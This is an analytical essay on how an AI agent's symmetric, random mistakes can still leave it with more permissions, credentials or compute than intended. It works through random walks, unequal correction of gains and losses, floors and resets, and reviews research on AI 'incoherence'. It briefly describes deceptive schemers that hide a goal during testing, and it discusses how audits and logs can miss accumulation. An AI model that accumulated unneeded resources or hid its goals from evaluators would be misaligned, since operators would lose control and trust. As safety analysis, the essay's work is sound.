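# How random errors add up to resource accumulation when gains outlast losses

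## What it would mean for an AI agent's random errors to cancel

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions as well as answering questions. It runs commands, edits files, calls other programs and sometimes spends money, all of which takes resources. A resource is anything that widens what an agent can do: permissions, credentials (the keys and passwords that open other systems), computing power or "compute", money, copies of the agent, and stored data. Most arguments about AI and power concern agents that seek resources on purpose, because resources help with almost any goal. An agent that isn't seeking resources can still end up with more than its operators intended by making mistakes. Whether it does depends on how the mistakes add up over thousands of steps.

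An agent that looks after a company's servers might need to read a billing table and request permission to write to it as well. Later, it might delete a key that the next day's backup job needs. The extra permission is a mistaken gain, an action that takes or keeps a resource the task does not need. The deleted key is a mistaken loss, an action that gives up, deletes or lets lapse a resource that the operators meant the agent to have. If mistaken gains and losses are equally frequent and equal in size, the agent's errors are symmetric, and a single number e can stand for the chance per step of each.

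"Cancel" has three senses here, and symmetric errors leave the agent about where it started in only one of them.

### The fair random walk

We count the agent's holdings in units, where zero is exactly what its operators intended. At each step the holdings rise by one unit with chance e, fall by one unit with chance e, and otherwise stay the same. Nobody reverses these changes, the holdings have no lower limit, and each step is independent of the ones before. The drift, or average change per step, is e − e = 0. When e = 1/2, every step is an error in one direction or the other, and the holdings follow a fair random walk, like the running score of a coin-tossing game.

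Even with zero drift, the typical distance of the holdings from zero keeps growing. If the holdings are x, the next toss makes them x + 1 or x − 1 with equal chance. The average of the two squares, (x + 1)² and (x − 1)², is x² + 1, so the average squared distance from zero grows by exactly one per step, whatever x is, and equals n after n steps. The spread (the standard deviation, or typical distance from the average) is the square root of that, √n. It is 10 units after 100 steps, 100 units after 10,000 and 1,000 units after a million. Real agents err less often than once per step. For a general e the spread is √(2en), so an agent with e = 1% has a spread of about 14 units after 10,000 steps. This spread also grows with the square root of n and never levels off.

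An agent's holdings are a sum of its errors, and the spread of that sum keeps growing as the agent takes more steps. The intuition that errors cancel is partly right, because the spread shrinks as a share of the steps taken, from 10% at 100 steps to 1% at 10,000. This is why averaging many noisy measurements works.

Errors can cancel on average, along a typical path, or for every agent in a large population. Symmetric errors cancel on average. If a million agents each take 10,000 steps of the fair walk, their mean holding will typically be within about 0.1 units of zero. This may be enough for an operator who cares only about the total, such as the fleet's combined cloud bill.

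A single agent's random errors mostly do not cancel along a typical path. After 10,000 steps, the agent is on average 80 units from zero, with less than a 1% chance of being exactly at zero. The walk is certain to return to zero if it goes on forever, but the average wait is infinite. Around 41% of long fair walks spend at least nine-tenths of their time on the same side of zero. An agent with perfectly symmetric errors would therefore often appear to have a steady tendency to accumulate resources, or to shed them.

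In a large population the errors certainly do not cancel for everyone. Of the million agents, about 23,000 finish more than 200 units above zero and about 1,350 finish more than 300 above, with as many at the same distances below. An operator whose worry is one agent with administrator rights that it should never have had gets no comfort from another agent that lost its keys. (How far the single largest holding runs ahead of the rest is a separate calculation, and so is what happens when people reverse losses faster than gains, in which case even the average moves.)

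### The hot mess theory

The walk assumes that gains and losses are equally likely and that each error is independent of the last. The idea that AI errors look like this draws heavily on a blog post by the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He observed that people are the smartest creatures, yet they are a "hot mess" of shifting and self-defeating aims. A familiar fear is that a superintelligent system would pursue a slightly wrong goal with total consistency and seize power as a step along the way, and Sohl-Dickstein doubted that it would be so consistent.

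Sohl-Dickstein's test was a small survey. Acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning listed 60 entities: animals and other organisms, well-known people, institutions and machine-learning models. One group of raters ranked them by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence, roughly how well a single fixed set of goals explains what the entity does. Within each category, the second group gave lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group ranked as smarter. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and said its main weakness was that the raters agreed about intelligence but disagreed wildly about coherence. He inferred from the result that AI failures would more likely resemble industrial accidents or misinformation than a takeover.

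He also acknowledged the caveat that most of his critics later pressed, which is that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its raw capability times the share of that capability it applies coherently. If capability rises tenfold while the coherent share halves, the agent is still five times as effective. Critics pointed out that people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, usually without noticing, even though the survey rated people as far less coherent than amoebas. A reader of Jakub's *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted the trend itself, since developers build AI systems in ways quite unlike those that produced animals and humans. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, concluded that if the survey showed anything, it was that coherence as the raters understood it has no bearing on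 how much harm one agent can do to another.

That objection is strong when the accumulation is accidental. An agent that has gained administrator rights by mistake can do damage with them through one more mistake, without any consistent aim.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Three years later Sohl-Dickstein and others, working through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, replaced the survey with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what kind of error a model makes when it makes one. Put the same question to a model thirty times. If it gives the same wrong answer each time, the error is bias. If its answers scatter, the error is variance. The two add up:

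ERROR = BIAS² + VARIANCE

Error-incoherence is the share of total error, summed over a set of questions, that is variance. A value of 0 means every error repeats exactly, and 1 means no error is systematic.

The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, and most took at least 30 samples per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), real software bugs from SWE-bench, with fixes checked by unit tests, and a set of questions about AI safety. The experiments also included small models trained for the study to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

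Their most robust finding is that, across the tasks and models, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that was variance. Harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were markedly more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. This controls for difficulty, but perhaps not for everything. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer options look defensible than a short one can, and that would be a property of the question rather than the model.

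The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or more incoherent on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. In the optimiser experiment, increasing the model's size reduced bias much faster than variance. They concluded that capable AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents and are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In their accompanying blog post, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, drifts into reading French poetry, and lets the plant melt down.

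They write in their discussion that variance typically accumulates over a trajectory unless something actively corrects it, which is almost a description of the random walk. Averaging several answers does correct it. When they averaged o4-mini's answers on GPQA, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. But an agent can't average over several attempts once it has taken an action it can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a key.

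RobertM objected that "incoherent" ordinarily describes an agent that cannot pursue anything effectively, whereas here it describes how much of a model's error is variance rather than bias, however small that error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent" and almost never wrong. He also thought the abstract was selective in what it reported about model size, since in the Gemma 3 family incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. Finally, he argued that the framework leaves out deceptive schemers, models that hide a goal and behave well until misbehaving suits them.

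One of the researchers, replying under RobertM's post, agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. Sohl-Dickstein conceded that the team had written the blog post hastily, and revised it to make explicit that the measure concerns the make-up of a model's errors, not how many it makes. The revised post calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence", and a new paragraph on limitations explains that measuring bias requires a well-defined target. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the conference website still has "incoherence" where the revised paper has "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein still maintained that scheming counts as bias, because a schemer consistently reaches an outcome nobody wanted. That seems right for a schemer that acts on its goal during the measurement, but one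 that behaves well throughout the tests adds nothing to either bias or variance.

### Measurements on newer models

The models in that study date from the summer of 2025 or earlier. The most direct re-examination since, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026), found a problem in the metric itself. In the multiple-choice setting, whenever a model's most common answer is correct, the bias term is zero and all of the error counts as variance. Graham and colleagues ran invented vote counts through the original code. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores 1.000, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. The most common answer is correct more often for better models, so the score can rise with model size even as the models contradict themselves less.

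On the hardest fifth of MMLU, Graham and colleagues then compared error-incoherence with four simpler measures, including how often two samples disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three open-weight families. They present this as refuting the claim that coherence degrades with size, but Hägele and colleagues made a weaker claim than that. The finding on reasoning length looks safer, because models are less accurate on questions that demand long reasoning, and lower accuracy should reduce error-incoherence, yet it rose.

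Graham and colleagues also tested 16 commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, on 175 questions chosen so that ambiguity or indifference could not explain a contradiction. Over 20 samples per question, the models gave the equivalent of 1.06 distinct positions on average. These were single questions without tools, and agents vary much more when they carry out tasks. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 8,000 runs, the average number of different action sequences on identical inputs ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which repeated 50 tasks, the result changed between runs on 18.0% of tasks for the most consistent model, which the paper labels GPT-Sol, and on 46.0% for the least consistent, Sonnet.

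Other recent results suggest that agents' errors recur. *MortarBench* (2026) tests agents on mortgage applications, with two versions of the documents for each question. After an error on the first version, an error on the second was 6.8 times as likely for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 times as likely for Gemini, where 1 would mean independent errors. The paper attributes the overwhelming majority of errors to false beliefs. The ratio alone doesn't quite prove this, because differences in difficulty between questions would raise it above 1 even if the errors on each question were random. But in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), repeated wrong answers from one model were often the same answer, and more so in models built for reasoning. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, found a similar pattern across whole runs. Further attempts by DeepSeek and Gemini succeeded in 70% of the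 cases that the same agent had solved the first time and in 6% of those it had not. So an agent's path through a task varies from run to run, but it tends to fail in the same places.

### From varying errors to balanced errors

The hot mess results don't guarantee that the effects of an agent's errors on its resources will cancel over time. Errors that vary from one attempt to the next may serve no fixed goal, including acquiring resources, but the agent could still take too much more often than it gives up too much.

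The third step works only if errors that vary also raise and lower the agent's resources evenly, and nobody has supplied that premise. Variance measures how widely the model's answers scatter around its central answer, and bias measures the distance from that central answer to the target. Neither measures whether a given error left the agent with more resources or fewer.

An agent's errors can look almost entirely random even when all of them are gains. Suppose a task needs three permissions, and the agent takes exactly three in 99 runs out of 100 and four in the remaining run. Measured by squared distance from the target, its average error is 0.01. Its average overshoot is also 0.01, so its squared bias is 0.0001, and the other 0.0099 is variance. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0.99. In general, an agent that errs with probability p, always upward and by the same amount, has an error-incoherence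 of 1 − p, so the rarer its one-sided mistakes, the more random it appears. A second agent that errs just as often but splits its errors evenly between gains and losses scores 1.00, only 0.01 higher. But after 10,000 runs in which nobody removes or restores anything, the first agent holds about 100 unneeded permissions, give or take 10, while the second, whose total follows a fair random walk, holds none on average, also give or take 10.

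Graham and colleagues found this effect in the multiple-choice data, and it carries over to resources. If an agent's usual action is correct, almost any pattern of lapses counts as variance. A high bias does not imply accumulation either. If an agent reliably deletes a key it should keep, its error is entirely bias, but it loses a resource each time.

The tasks behind the hot mess results can't show whether agents' errors cancel, because a wrong answer to a chemistry question neither gains nor loses resources. Finding out would require counting the mistakes that gain agents resources and the mistakes that lose them.

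The other weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose that errors are symmetric across a fleet, but that each agent has a slight lean fixed at the start by its prompt or setup. Half the agents err towards gain 55 times in 100, and the other half err towards loss 55 times in 100. The fleet's average is still zero, and a lean of that size would be hard to spot in a few dozen errors. After 10,000 errors each, the agents in the first half are on average 1,000 units up and those in the second half 1,000 units down, which is ten times the spread of the fair walk. Errors seem to recur within one agent in the mortgage and discovery tests, which makes this kind of lean more plausible than a fresh coin toss at every step.

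## Equal errors with unequal reversal

An agent whose errors are independent and equally likely to add or remove resources can still accumulate resources steadily if the people and programs around it correct losses more often than gains. A deleted key makes the next backup fail, so somebody restores it, but an extra permission causes no failure and can stay in place for years.

### The drift formula

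At each step the agent makes a mistaken gain of one unit with chance e. Let r_G be the chance that somebody, or some automatic process, undoes that gain. The chance that a step adds a unit that lasts is then e(1 − r_G). The agent also makes a mistaken loss with chance e, and if r_L is the chance that somebody undoes it, the chance that a step removes a unit for good is e(1 − r_L). The drift is the difference between the two:

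drift = e(1 − r_G) − e(1 − r_L) = e(r_L − r_G)

The errors cancel, as intuition suggests, but holdings still grow on average whenever people undo losses more reliably than gains. The error rate e affects only how fast they grow, so an agent with half the error rate accumulates resources half as fast per step.

With e = 0.05, an agent makes about 50 mistaken gains and 50 mistaken losses in 1,000 steps. Suppose its operators undo a fifth of the gains (r_G = 0.2) and nine-tenths of the losses (r_L = 0.9). That leaves 40 gains and 5 losses, so the agent ends up 35 units above where it started. This matches the formula, which gives 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.035 per step.

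A lasting change happens with probability 0.04 + 0.005 = 0.045 per step and always has size one, so the average squared change per step is 0.045. Subtracting the square of the drift leaves a variance of about 0.044 per step. Over 1,000 steps the variance adds up to about 44, which gives a standard deviation of about 6.6 units. Nearly every agent in this position therefore gains, since an agent that finished below its starting point would be more than five standard deviations below the average.

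If operators also undo nine-tenths of the gains, the drift is zero and the spread falls to about 3 units. The table gives results for several pairs of reversal chances, all with e = 0.05 and 1,000 steps.

| Chance of undoing a gain (r_G) | Chance of undoing a loss (r_L) | Average change in holdings | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | +35 | 6.6 |
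| 0.9 | 0.2 | −35 | 6.6 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | +1 | 7.1 |

The spread still grows when both kinds of error are corrected equally often. If each kind has a 0.9 chance of correction, one error in ten survives, and the surviving errors form a slower version of the fair random walk. After a million steps the spread is 100 units.

The formula assumes that the agent starts with enough to lose. An agent with three permissions can't lose 50, and once it has none left it can only gain. Over 1,000 steps at e = 0.05 without any reversal, an agent that starts with 30 units has only about a 0.3% chance of using them up. Over enough steps, though, any starting stock is likely to run out, and the result changes because holdings can't fall below zero.

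### How long a small asymmetry takes to outgrow the noise

The last row of the table shows how easily a slight asymmetry could pass for none. A gain of one unit is invisible against a spread of seven. But the drift adds up in proportion to the number of steps n, while the spread grows only with √n. If d is the drift and s is the spread of a single step, the two are equal when dn = s√n, or

n = (s/d)²

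For r_G = 0.49 and r_L = 0.51, the drift is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 and the squared spread per step is 0.05, so the average gain catches up with the spread after n = 0.05 / 0.000001 = 50,000 steps. Both are then 50 units, and about one agent in six is still below its starting point. After a million steps, the average gain is 1,000 units and the spread is 224. In the example with r_G = 0.2 and r_L = 0.9, the average gain catches up after only 36 steps. Halving the gap between the two reversal chances roughly quadruples the number of steps needed.

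Biologists face the same arithmetic when they track moving cells. *Analytical results on the Beauchemin model of lymphocyte migration* explains that, over long periods, the mean and variance of a walker's steps are enough to describe its motion well. *Describing Directional Cell Migration with a Characteristic Directionality Time* names the time scale above which a biased walk looks directional. Below that time scale, the data may not show whether a walk is biased. *Colonizing while migrating* followed 21 solitary cells of a type that builds the gut's nervous system and found a mean drift along one axis of 0.020 micrometres per minute, with a standard deviation of 0.062 between cells. The paper concluded that the motion was unbiased on average. But if the 21 tracks are independent, the standard error of their mean is about 0.014, which is compatible with no drift and also with a drift twice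 as large as the measured one. Even the measured drift would carry a cell about 29 micrometres in a day.

An operator could make the same inference about an agent whose holdings have barely moved in 1,000 steps, and it would be just as weak. By averaging over 100 similar agents, the operator can detect the 0.49 against 0.51 asymmetry after about 500 steps each, or 50,000 steps in total. Counting reversals directly takes about 1,250 mistakes of each kind, or 25,000 steps, to tell 0.49 from 0.51 with the same confidence, because the count isn't affected by chance differences in how many gains and losses the agent made.

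### Biased errors and biased persistence

An agent can also accumulate resources because it makes more mistaken gains than mistaken losses in the first place. If e_G and e_L are the separate chances of each, the general formula is

drift = e_G(1 − r_G) − e_L(1 − r_L)

Consider an agent that makes a mistaken gain on 4% of steps and a mistaken loss on 0.5% of steps, none of which are ever reversed. It has the same chances of a lasting gain and a lasting loss as the agent with symmetric errors and reversal chances of 0.2 for gains and 0.9 for losses. If corrections happen promptly, the two agents' net holdings have the same average, the same spread and the same probability of following any particular growth curve, so no amount of data on net holdings could distinguish them.

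Evolutionary biologists have run into this problem with family trees of living species. *Diversification of flowering plants in space and time* discusses a criticism of the usual methods, which is that infinitely many histories of species formation and extinction fit any dated tree equally well. It accepts the criticism as important and cites a reply that testing specific hypotheses, adding prior information and penalising complicated models can reduce the problem. That reply applies only partly to agents, because so far nobody has much good prior information about how agents' errors affect their resources.

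Outcomes can be a misleading guide to the errors behind them, as bacterial DNA shows, so it is safer to look at the errors directly. DNA has four letters, A, T, G and C, and the share of G and C in bacterial genomes runs from under 25% to over 75%, according to *Evidence That Mutation Is Universally Biased towards AT in Bacteria*. *Mutation Rate and Effective Population Size* counted new mutations in the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose genome is about 69% G and C, and found that only about 31% of them ran from A or T towards G or C. Biologists had long thought that genomes rich in G and C came from mutations that favoured those letters, but mutation alone would make this genome lose them. The rarer changes towards G and C must therefore survive more often. *Evolutionary jumps in bacterial GC content* lists selection and recombination, which affect which changes survive, as possible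 causes, along with chance.

The two biases can also offset each other. *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* used digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with mutations. When insertions and deletions were equally frequent, small populations evolved larger genomes and more new traits. When deletions were nine times as common as insertions, at the same total rate, the small populations lost that advantage. The drift formula has a similar break-even point. With r_G = 0.2 and r_L = 0.9, an agent would need to make eight mistaken losses for every mistaken gain to keep its holdings level on average.

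To separate biased errors from biased persistence, an operator needs a log of every mistake as it happens, including those later corrected, with the time and author of each correction. Periodic snapshots of the agent's permissions are not enough. If an agent deletes a key on Monday and a colleague restores it on Tuesday, a weekly snapshot contains neither event, so an operator relying on it will undercount losses and conclude that the agent is biased towards gain. Over 1,000 steps, a full log would contain about 50 gains, 50 losses and 55 corrections for the agent with symmetric errors, and about 40 gains, 5 losses and no corrections for the biased agent.

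This distinction affects which remedies work. Retraining an agent to be even-handed does nothing if it is already even-handed. Undoing more of the gains works in both cases. The symmetric agent's operators must raise r_G from 0.2 to 0.9, while the biased agent's operators must raise it from zero to 0.875.

### Two kinds of forgotten loss

Agents keep notes between sessions, and their notes go out of date. Suppose an agent shuts down a rented server that its task still needs. In its next session it reads an old note that lists the server, has no record of the shutdown, and starts the server again. The agent has actually reversed the loss because it forgot about it, so this reversal belongs in r_L and raises the drift, and the company pays for the server.

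In a different case, the agent deletes a key but nobody removes it from the inventory, which then lists a resource that doesn't exist. Suppose that in 1,000 steps an agent makes 50 mistaken gains and 50 mistaken losses, nobody reverses any of them, and the inventory omits one loss in five. The listed holdings rise by 10 units, although the true holdings do not change on average and r_L is still zero.

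One can tell them apart by checking the resource itself, either by asking the cloud provider which servers are running or by trying the key. The answer can change over time, because an agent that finds that a listed key no longer works may request a new one. The missing entry has then led to a real reversal.

Extinction estimates have the same kind of gap in their records. *Five major shifts of diversification through the long evolutionary history of Magnoliidae* notes that analyses without fossils give extremely low extinction rates for old groups with few living species, although those groups were probably more diverse in the past. In its preliminary analyses, *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes* found little support for mass extinctions, but left open whether none occurred or whether data on living species can't reveal them. Similarly, an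 operator who sees only what an agent holds now can't tell how much it has lost.

Forgetting can also affect gains. An agent that forgets it holds an unneeded permission won't hand it back, which lowers r_G. Poor memory could therefore push the drift upwards through both gains and losses. However, an agent may also forget a resource it needs and let it lapse, which is a mistaken loss.

### Removal that grows with the stock

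The drift formula treats each mistaken gain as either promptly undone or permanent, so holdings grow linearly. In many systems, however, an unneeded resource remains subject to removal for as long as it exists. For example, accounts expire, administrators review permissions each quarter, and budget checks uncover idle servers. As unneeded resources accumulate, there are more of them to remove.

Let mistaken gains arrive at a rate λ per week, and let each unit have a chance μ of removal in any given week. If the agent holds M unneeded units on average, then M changes each week by about

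λ − μM

Growth stops when removals match arrivals, at the plateau M = λ/μ. If an agent picks up 2 unneeded permissions a week and each lasts 50 weeks on average, then μ = 1/50 and the plateau is 100, roughly the number it picks up in 50 weeks. Starting from zero, the average after t weeks is 100 × (1 − e^(−t/50)), where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, not the error rate. The average reaches 50 permissions in about 35 weeks, 65 after a year and 88 after two.

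Chemists use the same model for a substance that forms at a constant rate while each of its molecules has a fixed chance of breaking down. *A practical guide to stochastic simulations of reaction-diffusion processes* (Erban, Chapman and Maini, 2007) derives the equation step by step and shows that the long-run variance equals the long-run mean. The holdings in the example therefore settle around 100, with a standard deviation of √100 = 10. They follow a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent events, so the chance that the agent has no unneeded permissions at a given time is about 1 in 10⁴³.

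In the early weeks, it is hard to tell a curve that will level off from one that won't. After 10 weeks the plateau model gives an average of 18 units and a straight line gives 20, with a spread of more than 4 in either case. An operator would have to wait about the typical lifetime of a permission, a year in this example, to see the bend clearly.

The plateau also depends on removals increasing as the stock grows. If a security team can close only 1.5 permissions a week, however many there are, and the agent gains 2 a week, the surplus grows by 26 a year without limit. If reviews cover most systems but miss those where 5% of the gains land, 0.1 permissions a week become permanent, and the surplus keeps growing at that rate after the rest has levelled off.

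The number of unrepaired losses also levels off. Suppose that the agent also makes 2 mistaken losses a week and that somebody repairs each one within half a week on average. About one needed resource is then missing at any time. The agent's net holdings average 100 − 1 = 99 units above what its operators intended, even though its errors are symmetric and its operators eventually reverse every one. Both reversal chances are 1, so the drift formula correctly gives a long-run slope of zero. The 99 extra units exist because mistaken gains last longer than mistaken losses.

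### Resets to a baseline

Operators can also correct everything at once by rebuilding the agent's environment from a fixed template, which removes whatever the agent shouldn't have and restores whatever it has lost. Physicists call this stochastic resetting when the resets come at random times.

*Diffusion with Stochastic Resetting* (Evans and Majumdar, 2011) studies a particle that moves at random, with no preferred direction, and jumps back to its starting point at a constant average rate. Without resets, its spread grows with the square root of time, as in the fair random walk. With resets, however rare, the spread stops growing and the particle's position settles into a fixed distribution.

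The level at which the spread settles follows from one fact about the walk. In an agent with symmetric errors and no other correction, the average squared distance from the baseline grows by 2e per step after each reset. If ρ is the chance of a reset at each step, the average time since the last one is about 1/ρ steps. The average squared distance is therefore 2e/ρ, and the spread is

√(2e/ρ)

For e = 0.05 and a reset every 1,000 steps on average, the spread is 10 units. It is still 10 units after a million steps, whereas without resets it would be 316. The same reasoning suggests that regular resets keep the spread smaller than random resets of the same frequency. With a reset exactly every 1,000 steps, the average time since the last reset is 500 steps, and the spread averaged over the cycle is about 7.

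Large surpluses can occur even when the spread is bounded. In Evans and Majumdar's result, the distribution falls away exponentially on both sides of the baseline. Its tails are fatter than those of a normal distribution because some particles go a long time without a reset. In the example, about 7 agents in 1,000 are more than 30 units above the baseline at any moment, compared with between one and two in a normal distribution with the same spread.

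Uneven resetting fattens the tails further. *Diffusion with doubly stochastic resetting* (2025) analyses a reset rate that fluctuates over time, but the simplest case is a fleet split into two halves with different fixed rates. If operators reset agents at random, on average every 100 steps in one half and every 10,000 in the other, the average agent has gone about 5,000 steps since its last reset. Operators who looked only at the average reset rate, about one every 200 steps, would expect a much shorter time.

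Resets that act from either side of the baseline also limit how far a drift carries an agent, but they don't remove the drift. Evans, Majumdar and Schehr's *Stochastic Resetting and Applications* (2019) shows that under resetting, the position of a particle with a constant drift still settles into a fixed distribution, but a lopsided one. *Resetting dynamics in a system with quenched disorder* (2026) found the same for a walker with a net bias, which took longer to settle than a less biased one when resets returned it to its starting point. The average distance from the baseline is the drift divided by the chance of a reset at each step. For the agent with a drift of 0.035 and a reset every 1,000 steps on average, that is 35 units, and at any moment about 6% of such agents are more than 100 units above the baseline.

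Many real reviews correct in one direction only. An access audit checks for permissions that an account shouldn't have, but rarely for missing ones. In *Asymmetric Stochastic Resetting*, Plata, Gupta and Azaele (2020) worked out what happens when resets act only on a particle above the baseline, with a floor at zero. They had in mind populations, which disasters can cut suddenly but nothing raises as suddenly. Above the baseline the distribution falls off exponentially, and below it the distribution is flat. With a baseline of 20 units, e = 0.05 and an audit every 1,000 steps on average, their formula puts the agent below the baseline 74% of the time, with average holdings of about 14.5, so audits like these make an agent with symmetric errors lose resources.

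Reversing only losses has the opposite effect, and the average gain has no upper limit. In *Random walk with random resetting to the maximum*, Majumdar, Sabhapandit and Schehr (2015) studied a fair random walk in which the walker has a small chance ρ, at each step, of returning to the highest point it has reached. The average position, which is zero without resets, grows steadily by about √(ρ/2) per step. With one-unit steps, a 1% chance of a reset produces an average gain of about 650 units in 10,000 steps, more than six times the standard deviation of an ordinary fair walk.

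This model fits a backup policy that restores an agent to the fullest set of access it has ever had. Each mistaken gain that sets a new record is included in the next restore. The reset keeps holdings bounded only if the template matches what the operators intended. An operator who saves the agent's current state as the new template after each quiet month loses that bound.

### The exact conditions for cancellation

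Prompt corrections, gradual removal and resets all affect how long a mistake survives, so one formula for the average covers them. Let S_G(k) be the chance that a mistaken gain is still in place k steps after the agent made it, and S_L(k) the same for a mistaken loss. Every past step contributed a gain and a loss with the same chance e, so the average holdings after n steps are

e × the sum of [S_G(k) − S_L(k)] over k = 0, 1, …, n − 1

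Symmetric errors cancel on average at every moment if and only if gains and losses have identical survival curves. Errors with equal overall chances of reversal can still fail to cancel, as in the case of the agent with 99 surplus units.

If the curves differ, the long-run result depends on the mistakes that are never reversed. If a larger share of gains than of losses is permanent, average holdings grow linearly, however small the difference. If every mistake is eventually reversed, and gains and losses last T_G and T_L on average, then average holdings settle at e(T_G − T_L), which is zero only if the two lifetimes are equal.

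Keeping a typical path near the baseline requires more than a zero average. When the average is zero, the average squared distance from the baseline is about e times the sum over k of S_G(k) + S_L(k), which stays bounded only if every mistake is eventually reversed and the average lifetime is finite. If the two curves are equal and one in ten mistakes on each side is permanent, the average stays at zero but the spread grows without limit.

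All of this assumes that the agent never runs out of things to lose and that its mistakes have a fixed size. Mistakes proportional to what the agent holds behave differently, since a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the original. *A Model for Genome Size Evolution* found that genomes tend to shrink under symmetric gains and losses whose size grows with the genome. The errors don't have to be independent to cancel on average, but dependence widens the spread. If mistakes come in runs of ten of the same kind, at the same overall rate, the spread is about three times as large.

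## Floors, absorbing states and survivors

An agent with no permissions can't lose one, and the drift formula leaves out this floor. Near the floor, holdings rise on average even when gains and losses are equally likely and nobody corrects either.

### What a floor adds

A floor is a level below which holdings cannot fall. If the fair walk starts at zero with a floor at zero, an agent at zero stays there when its next mistake is a loss.

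To find out how much the floor adds, imagine a second agent that makes exactly the same mistakes but can go into debt. The two move together except when the first is at zero and a loss comes along. The second agent then sinks one unit to a new low, and the first stays where it is. So the gap between them always equals the deepest debt that the second agent has reached so far. The second agent's holdings average zero, which means that the first agent's average is the average deepest debt. After n steps that is about

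√(2n/π)

or 8 units after 100 steps, 80 after 10,000 and 800 after a million. That is also a fair walk's average distance from zero without a floor, but half of such walks are below zero. The floor in effect folds the lower half of the paths onto the upper half.

The growth slows because the floor affects an agent only when it is at the floor. The chance of being there after n steps is about √(2/(πn)), which is 8% after 100 steps and 0.8% after 10,000. Half the steps from the floor are blocked losses, so the average rises by 0.04 units per step at the hundredth step and by 0.004 at the ten-thousandth. Doubling the average therefore takes four times as many steps, compared with twice as many under steady drift. If e = 0.05, an agent makes about 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 steps, and a floor alone leaves it with 25 units on average, compared with 350 for the agent whose operators undo a fifth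 of its gains and nine-tenths of its losses.

The floor raises an agent's average holdings more when the agent starts closer to it. After 10,000 fair steps, agents that start with 30 units hold 83 on average, agents that start with 100 hold 117, and agents that start with 300 still hold 300 to within a tenth of a unit, because almost none of them have reached the floor. Security teams usually try to give an account only the access it needs, which is sensible for other reasons but starts an agent close to the floor, where it soon has nothing left to lose by mistake but can still gain.

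### Keeping the maximum

A walk's running maximum is the highest level it has reached so far. A fair walk is as likely to go up as down, so its running maximum averages about √(2n/π), just as its deepest debt does. Once a path touches a level, it is equally likely to finish above or below it, so about twice as many paths reach the level as finish above it. After 10,000 steps, about 2.3% of fair walks finish more than 200 units up, and about 4.6% have been that high at some point.

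An agent could keep a higher resource limit without keeping the resources themselves. Suppose a cloud provider raises an agent's server quota whenever its use sets a new record, and never lowers it. The number of servers in use wanders up and down but on average equals the baseline, while the quota averages 80 servers above the baseline after 10,000 steps. An operator who watched only the use would see no trend, although the agent could at any moment start 80 more servers than anybody intended.

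The quota grows by only 80 units because, after each fall, use has to climb all the way back before it can set another record. In the model by Majumdar and colleagues, a 1% chance of jumping back to the record at each step adds about 650 units over the same period. If somebody undid every loss immediately and left every gain in place, the agent would gain 5,000 units.

### Life's left wall

A floor might explain why the most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than anything alive three billion years ago. Palaeontologists have argued about this trend for decades, and many people read it as progress. Stephen Jay Gould explained it differently in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994). Life began as bacteria, about as simple as a living thing can be, and he called this lower limit the "left wall". Lineages that became simpler moved into space that simple organisms already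 occupied. Occasionally a lineage became more complex and moved into empty space, so the range could widen only towards greater complexity. Bacteria remained the most common form of life throughout. The Irish Times review of his book *Full House* (1996) quoted his phrase for this process, "random motion away from simple beginnings".

In the book, Gould argued more generally that people misread trends because they picture "a thing moving either up or down" when the variation in a whole system is expanding or contracting. The holdings of a fleet of agents above a floor spread out in this way. After 10,000 fair steps, the average is 80 units and the best-supplied agents have several hundred, but the most common holdings are still those at the very bottom.

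Gould anticipated the objection that lineages far from the wall, which can move either way, might still tend to become more complex. He cited two early studies that found no such tendency, one by the biologist Daniel McShea on the vertebrae of mammals and one by George Boyajian on the shells of ammonites, extinct relatives of squid. Later work has given him less support. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* tested models of change in the backbones of mammals and their extinct relatives, and rejected both a random walk and a steady long-term push towards complexity. In the models that fitted best, complexity hovered around one level and then shifted to another. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* found changes that were both directional and sustained. By contrast, Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*,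 argued that the growth of complexity as a whole is most reasonably read as incidental.

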